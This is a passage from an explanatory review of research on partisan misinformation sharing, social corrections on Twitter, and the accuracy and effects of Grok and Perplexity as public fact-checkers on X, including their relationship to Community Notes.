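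The *Nature* study has a different weakness. Laypeople may distrust a news site just because they have never heard of it, which would count against small partisan outlets. The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone, because the Community Notes study doesn't use ratings of outlets and the *Nature* study doesn't depend on contributors choosing posts.

Both studies mainly concern American politics. The *Nature* paper also examines seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, including a survey experiment in 16 countries in which conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19. It cites evidence that conservative politicians in Britain and Germany linked to lower-quality news than liberal ones did. But evidence from one health topic and a set of politicians cannot show that the pattern holds for ordinary users everywhere. The pattern could also change with events. The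 magazine *Reason* suggests that Democrats probably shared more dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, though it offers no data.

### What people share after a correction

Flagging tells readers that a post is misleading. A correction can also address the person who posted it, and Mosleh's team tested such corrections on Twitter around the start of the 2020 election year. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results.

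The researchers chose 2,000 users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. Bot accounts that looked human replied publicly and politely, saying that the story might not be true and linking to an article on the fact-checking site Snopes. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* reports that over the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became just over 1% more partisan and about 3% more toxic in language.

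The effects were small and appeared only in retweets, not in posts that users wrote themselves. Rand thinks this is because people retweet quickly, and a public correction may shift their attention from accuracy to embarrassment. That would explain why an accuracy prompt, which accuses nobody, had the opposite effect in the team's earlier research. However, the experiment didn't measure embarrassment. Mosleh said in the University of Exeter's *Twitter experiment finds correcting misinformation makes problem worse* that the findings are a reason to be cautious about encouraging people "to go around correcting each other online".

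He sounded more positive four years later. In *Social Ties More Effective Than Shared Politics in Garnering Engagement* (Martel and Mosleh, 2025), he said that talking about a correction is better than ignoring it, even if the conversation starts with disagreement, because discussion could lead to longer-lasting changes in belief. The two statements are compatible if the conversation continues, but a single reply that leads only to a brief argument may do no good.

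### Who responds to one

*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) is a second analysis of the same Twitter experiment, so it is not independent evidence. It examines what makes people respond to a correction at all, since an earlier study had found that Twitter users ignored 73% of corrections.

Six of the bots presented themselves as Democrats and six as Republicans. The researchers randomly decided which kind would correct each user, and whether the bot would follow the user and like three of their tweets the day before. They counted it as engagement if the user replied to, liked or retweeted the correction, or deleted the false post.

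When the bot shared the user's politics, following the user and liking their posts beforehand raised engagement by 6.6 percentage points. Without that contact, shared politics made almost no difference (0.3 points). Most of the extra engagement seems to have been hostile. Negative responses rose by 5.2 points, while positive ones rose by a statistically insignificant 1.4. The sample was too small to show that the two increases differed.

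Contact from a bot of the opposite party was harder to study because many users seem to have blocked it. In that group, 18% of corrections never arrived, compared with 4 to 6% in the others. The researchers adjusted for this by giving more weight to users who would probably have received the message even from an opposite-party bot that had followed them. After this adjustment, the estimated effect of contact across both parties was 5.3 points.

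In two surveys, with 808 and 948 people, participants said what they would do in a similar situation. Here too, prior contact made people more likely to say they would reply. This may be because they felt obliged to. In another survey, with 1,606 people, those who imagined that someone had followed them and liked their tweets felt more obliged to answer, whether or not the message was a correction.

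The pattern changed among the strongest partisans, roughly the most extreme quarter of each sample. In the first survey, contact made them more likely to answer someone from their own party but less likely to answer an opponent, and the Twitter data showed a similar split. Martel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive.

### Did shared politics matter?

In his April 2025 comment on the study, Mosleh wrote that "we found no evidence that shared political partisanship increased engagement on its own". This is accurate for the Twitter experiment and for each of the two reply surveys separately. But when the researchers combined the surveys, shared politics increased willingness to reply by a statistically significant 5.1 points. Contact increased it by 9.3 points, and the difference between the two effects was not significant.

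The results don't really conflict. The plausible range for the effect of shared politics on Twitter ran from about minus 6 to plus 6 points, so a true effect of 5 points could easily have gone undetected. The surveys had more statistical power but measured only what people said they would do. Shared politics probably helps a little, but the evidence for prior contact is more consistent. The press release Mosleh wrote with Cameron Martel, which describes a "smaller effect" for politics, fits the full results better than his comment does.

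He also wrote that contact works "regardless of political alignment". The Twitter evidence for this is clear only within the same party, and he notes the exception among strong partisans in his comment.

### What this means for correction by a bot

Mosleh's comment leaves open what automated corrections should look like. Martel and colleagues suggest that a platform's correction bots might do better if they only correct people they have recently followed or interacted with, and if they share those people's politics or show none.

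A bot with no visible politics seems safer, because it would avoid at least some of the blocking and wouldn't have to pretend to belong to a party. This is an inference, since every bot in the Twitter experiment displayed a party affiliation.

It is less clear whether a bot could use the follow-and-like approach openly. Users in the experiment thought they were dealing with people, and they may feel no duty to answer a machine that followed them automatically. Following and liking would probably have even less effect if a platform did it to millions of users. Twitter's security systems had already interfered with the experiment's 12 accounts, so the team could not send all 2,000 corrections. The AI conversations did reduce conspiracy beliefs among people who knew they were talking to a machine, but those people had agreed to take part, and the conversations were private.

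Community Notes lets people correct a post without having any relationship with the person who posted it. X now lets AI systems write notes, which human contributors then rate. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of seven months of data, found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human ones. Raters most often criticised the AI notes as unnecessary, but praised their sourcing and neutral tone. Because a note appears under the post as the judgement of many users, it may feel less like a rebuke from a stranger, although neither of Mosleh's correction papers tested that.

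Someone who asks a chatbot directly whether a post is true has started the conversation, so the bot doesn't need to win their attention. But if a user tags Grok in the replies to another person's post, that person receives a public correction they never requested, much like the users in the 2021 experiment.

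## AI fact-checking on X: the study of Grok and Perplexity

In March 2025, the chatbot Grok began publicly answering anyone on X who tagged it under a post. Within months, "@grok is this true?" had become a common response to surprising posts. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a bot that works the same way. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. This is Mosleh's most direct research on generative AI and misinformation, and the basis for his claim that AI fact-checking already operates at scale.

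### Counting the requests

The researchers started with all English-language posts that tagged either bot and picked out those asking for a fact-check. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that 447,083 of these requests took the basic "is this true?" form. Together, fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, which implies about 22 million interactions.

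The share depends on what counts as a request. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used an LLM to sort 169,137 multilingual exchanges with Grok by purpose, and it classed 17.8% as verification. Some requests are jokes or jabs at the person who posted. Renault and his co-authors excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and an LLM judged 24.4% to be rhetorical or to contain no question. Removing a quarter of the larger study's total would still leave about 1.25 million requests in eight months.

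The paper first appeared in December 2025. According to Wack and Warren, the fifth version, from September 2026, has a new title (*Fact-checking using AI*), two more authors (Hause Lin and Gordon Pennycook) and a lower count of requests (1,555,275). It is still a preprint, and Rand's *Journal Articles* page, which has entries up to September 2026, does not list it as published or in press.

### How often the bots are right

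Scoring a chatbot's reply means reducing it to a verdict, which is harder when the reply hedges, as many do. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed or declined. The two agreed on 84% of the replies overall, and on 99% of those that both had rated either true or false. Nearly all their disagreements therefore involved replies that at least one of them had rated mixed or declined.

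When users asked both bots about the same post, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating on 52.6% of posts and contradicted each other outright on 13.6%, with one calling the claim true and the other false. They differed by less on the remaining 33.8%, and some of that difference is probably noise in the scoring. The outright contradictions are more serious, because one bot was wrong if both were judging the same claim.

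Wack and Warren found closer agreement in 2026. They asked Perplexity's search model about posts that Grok had already rated. Excluding posts the model couldn't resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Those figures also exclude Grok's mixed answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 52.6%. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because the two bots may both rely on the same mistaken web page.

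A better test of accuracy is to compare the bots with professional fact-checkers. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok matched the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers matched each other only 64.0% of the time. A bot that reached that level would be as good a substitute for a fact-checker as another fact-checker, and to score much higher it would have to predict that person's individual habits of judgment. Measured against 64.0% rather than 100%, Grok fell short by 9.5 points. This comparison doesn't show whether the fact-checkers were right, and a mistake they all shared would count against a bot that avoided it.

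A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. That is far too wide to rank Grok against Perplexity, let alone to compare their accuracy by topic. The researchers did find that both bots were significantly below 64%, which is possible with so few posts because the comparison uses the same posts throughout. But the result was fragile, as the September version shows:

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
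|---|---|---|
| Posts rated by professionals | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

More than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other, and the rest from a better score for Grok. Wack and Warren attribute the newer figure to "Grok-3", a particular version of the model, so the two columns may not be exactly comparable. Still, Grok now looks close to a typical fact-checker on the posts people ask about.

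In the February version, Grok also did better through its API, which developers use to send questions directly to a model, than it did on X. Rand gives a figure of 64% for the Grok-4 API, level with the fact-checkers. The API model may have been newer than the one behind many of the replies on X. Other possible reasons are that the public bot has to be brief and fast (its median response time was 2.68 minutes in Bobek and colleagues' data) and that a model questioned months later can find reporting that didn't exist when the user asked. If hindsight explains much of the gap, the API result overstates how well Grok would serve users, who need the answer on the day. Giving both versions the same posts at the same moment would settle whether hindsight is the reason.

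Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the paper's first version that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had flagged as misleading. Wack and Warren's figures imply a similar rate for Grok in 2026. Among posts with a published note and a clear verdict from Grok, Grok rated about a fifth true. However, 37.4% of the notes on those "true" posts objected to framing, missing context or a side detail, not the central claim. A bot that checks only whether a post is literally true will miss posts that are accurate but misleading.

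Better evidence might improve AI fact-checking more than a better model would. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere asked 15 LLMs to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated each of more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled, but did better when given curated evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Grok's public answers often lack a clear source. Only 30.4% of those that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

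### Who asks which bot, and about whom

According to Rand's summary, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to ask Perplexity. These figures depend on inferences about users' politics, as in the Community Notes study. Moderate errors in those inferences probably wouldn't erase the large gap for Grok, but the smaller gap for Perplexity is less certain.

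Users of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts questioned. Grok and Perplexity also both rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. This fits Mosleh's earlier results from fact-checkers and Community Notes, and Grok's ratings are harder to dismiss as liberal bias because Elon Musk's company built it.

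Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, notes that Grok still relies on sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Someone who thinks those sources lean left will not find Grok's verdicts reassuring. The bots also rate only posts that someone chose to question, so their ratings have the same selection problem as the Community Notes figures. The ratings are a third type of evidence that Republicans share more misinformation, but they don't establish how much more.

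### What the answers do to beliefs

Renault and his co-authors also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, having registered their analysis plan in advance. AI fact-checks moved people's beliefs toward the verdict and made those beliefs more accurate. The effects were similar in size to those in earlier studies of professional fact-checking. Mosleh was presumably referring to this similarity when he said in 2026 that AI and professional fact-checks work about equally well. The comparison is only approximate because the studies used different claims and participants.

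The results changed when participants knew which model had written the fact-check. Reactions to Grok then split by party, but reactions to Perplexity did not. Rand adds that trust in Grok is highly polarised. The difference may simply be that fewer people associate Perplexity with a political side.

On X, every answer carries the bot's name, so the version of the experiment in which people knew they were reading Grok is closest to real life. The split over Grok also matters more because of who asks which bot. If a Republican asks Grok and a Democrat asks Perplexity about the same posts, they will get opposite verdicts on 136 of every 1,000 (assuming the posts that both bots had rated are typical), and each may have reason to distrust the other's source. Rand calls this "different political tribes, different AI referees". The split over Grok could fade if Musk became less prominent in politics,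 or spread to other models if their owners became more prominent.

Some evidence suggests that AI can correct people against their political leanings. LSE USAPP (2025), a London School of Economics blog on American politics, describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and the author concluded that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such content. On elections, the best evidence still comes from long private conversations with Republicans about claims of fraud in the 2020 vote. A two-sentence reply from Grok in a public argument is a much weaker treatment, so there is no reason to expect the same effect from it.

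People who shift their beliefs toward an AI's verdict may also do so when the verdict is wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found that AI fact-checks could leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023). The models have improved a great deal since then, so errors should be rarer, but a persuasive fact-checker still misleads people when it makes one.

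### Wars, breaking news and fake images

The errors are most visible in wartime. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 conflict and found Grok's checks inconsistent, while AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled videos from other wars were circulating widely. The larger war that began in February 2026 brought far more manipulated material. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during that war Grok sometimes missed manipulated content and sometimes identified it correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Mantzarlis reports that Grok also spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack and the killing of Alex Pretti, and that X's head of product has publicly corrected the chatbot.

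Cameron Martel told Glauser that LLMs have no existing body of information about events still in progress. This is only part of the explanation for Grok, because it draws on live discussion on X. But in the first hours of a crisis, much of that discussion may be the rumours that users are asking about. Martel thinks AI is much better suited to well-debunked conspiracy theories and myths that people keep repeating.

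None of this contradicts the accuracy figures. Mantzarlis strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single fast-moving story, but accepts that its assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale". An average over eight months of mostly ordinary posts is a poor guide to accuracy on the first day of a war. Splitting the 188 posts by how old the news was when the user asked would be useful, although each group would contain very few posts.

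Chatbots also struggle with images, as the Brennan Center found before the midterms. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a similar problem when most of the chatbots it asked said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. The question was part of a trial in which Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and it identified 39 major errors in the first five months. AI companies objected to the test method. The 39 errors can't be compared with the 57.9% because they are a count, not an error rate.

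In Wack and Warren's data, 5% of the answered requests concerned whether a picture or video was authentic. The true share is probably higher, because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct" but not "is this real", which is how many people would ask about a photograph.

Chatbots performed better in other tests. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on false stories from foreign propaganda campaigns. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. A search engine is a more realistic alternative than a panel of professionals for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot.

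In Full Fact's trial, some of the chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. Part of the chatbots' apparent accuracy therefore depends on the work of human fact-checkers, and would suffer if chatbots replaced them.

### Community Notes after Grok

There are signs that some contributors to Community Notes are stopping. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below that projection.

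Renault and his co-authors also saw a "substantial reduction" in proposed notes. They speculate that LLMs may be a substitute for Community Notes rather than a complement, but caution that their data provide no evidence of a causal effect. The same caution applies to Zhou and Hou. Their baseline period included Trump's return to office and Meta's announcement that it would copy Community Notes, both of which could have raised activity temporarily, so some decline might have followed anyway. Indicator also reported signs of fatigue among contributors in October 2025.

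Bobek and colleagues concluded instead that Grok complements Community Notes. Only 4.9% of the posts on which users had tagged Grok received any note, and posts with more requests to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful one. But all their data come from after the launch. If Grok led contributors to gradually leave the programme, notes would become scarcer on every post, whether or not anyone had tagged Grok, and comparing posts would not reveal the decline. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Grok influences the notes. Zhou and Hou's before-and-after design has problems, but it is more relevant to the narrow question of decline.

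Grok and Community Notes do different jobs, so replacing one with the other would lose something. Grok is faster. In early 2026 its median reply took 59 seconds, whereas the median published note on the same posts appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. It also covers more, with about thirty answers for every post that had a published note. And it can tell people that a post is *true*, which it did for 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. X's rules never allow Community Notes to display that, so they don't help readers who wrongly doubt an accurate story. Contributors still wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in Wack and Warren's sample.

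However, the median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had only 44 views and no likes, while a published note appears under the post for everyone to read. Unlike notes, Grok's replies don't have to pass the bridging algorithm.

AI note writers, which X began allowing in September 2025, are meant to combine the speed of an LLM with the approval of human raters. One research team ran its own writer on the live platform for three months. According to the team's summary, reproduced by Human Progress, the system handles text, images and video, searches the web and X, and writes a note giving context. Earlier tests had relied on benchmarks or paid raters, so this was the first to test an LLM's fact-checks through the same process as real notes. In R Street Institute's evaluation, AI notes needed few ratings, which also suggests that the approach works.

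The AI writers' share of helpful notes grew from about 11% in December 2025 to 18% in early January, and Indicator later reported that eight bots were writing half of X's Community Notes. The bots may keep the number of published notes up while the volunteers leave, but they don't replace the raters, and Zhou and Hou found that ratings were falling too. If the raters also lose interest, there could be too few people to approve the notes the bots draft.
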